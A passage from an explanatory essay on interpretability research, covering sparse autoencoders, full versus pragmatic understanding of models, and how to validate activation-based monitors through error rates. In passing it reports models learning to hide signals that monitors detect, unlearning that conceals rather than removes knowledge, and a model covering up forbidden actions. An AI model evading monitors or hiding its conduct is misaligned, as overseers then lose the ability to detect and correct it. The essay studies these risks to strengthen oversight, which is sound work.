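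They also regret how they studied sparse autoencoders in 2024, when they mostly tracked reconstruction error and sparsity. They found it unclear what a lower but still non-zero error meant. They learned more when they predicted that probes built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and the prediction failed. They think a proxy task can be about understanding, as long as it involves a prediction that could turn out false. For example, someone who claims to know why a model deceives should be able to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops it. On this point they agree with the stricter proposals.

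Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

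Gao also argues that progress in the ambitious programme can be measured. Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room to improve but also shows how far away the goal is. Gao proposes fully explaining a model the size of GPT-1 first, then applying the lessons to larger ones.

One reply to the essay argues that full understanding is unattainable, because answering a question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate the answer. Weaker, approximate arguments still have to account for self-repair and for components that work against the right answer. Another reply argues that the pragmatic approach has limits, because optimising a model against an internal signal of bad behaviour also favours hiding that signal, and a deeper understanding might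 be harder to evade.

A more recent paper, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives the ambitious side some support. It argues that most neurons are understandable even in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that much of the evidence for superposition came from poor tools and flaws in older architectures. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but if it holds, researchers could study networks directly, without first training a dictionary. Neurons that are easy to label would make circuits much easier to propose, but the labels would need the same tests as before, because a neuron can look simple in one dataset and quite different in another, as the BERT study found.

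In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been more tractable. The team changed focus partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, so people who read only its text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors built on its translation tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

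### Error rates and explanations

A monitor and an explanation need different evidence, even when they use the same activations. A monitor only has to raise an alarm in the right cases. To validate it, researchers need to test it on realistic examples of good and bad behaviour and count the misses and false alarms.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations involve serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check the alarms, and explaining how the monitor works internally would not change the figures. Rare failures also take many examples to rule out. If a monitor catches all of 300 known cases, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, since a monitor with that rate would catch all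 300 about 5% of the time.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked individual neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That comparison is enough for choosing a detector, but it doesn't establish that a neuron's label is right, because the label could be wrong without making the detector any worse.

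Natural language autoencoders can be used both to monitor a model and to explain its actions. A monitor could flag any conversation where a description mentions deception, and researchers could then count the errors. A low error rate isn't enough to show that the description gives the real reason for the model's action, because a flag can be correct even if the stated motive is invented. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings by independent methods.

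A monitor's error rate holds only for cases like those in the test. Later cases may differ because the model changes, users behave differently, or training teaches the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Understanding mechanism is useful here because knowing what a monitor responds to helps people guess which changes will break it, though they still have to measure the new error rate.

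Shone and Dunlap also give an example where a good score concealed the wrong mechanism. Developers use "unlearning" to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and they often judge it by how badly the model does on a test of that knowledge. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The difference matters a great deal if someone can later bring the knowledge back, though not to a developer who only wants the model to fail the test.

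Some questions are about what led to a single decision, so there is no error rate to measure. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team increasingly investigates particular incidents, such as a model's attempts to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. Investigators can rerun the situation, change the suspected cause and see whether the model acts differently. They can't learn why it made that decision from a monitor's record on thousands of other conversations.
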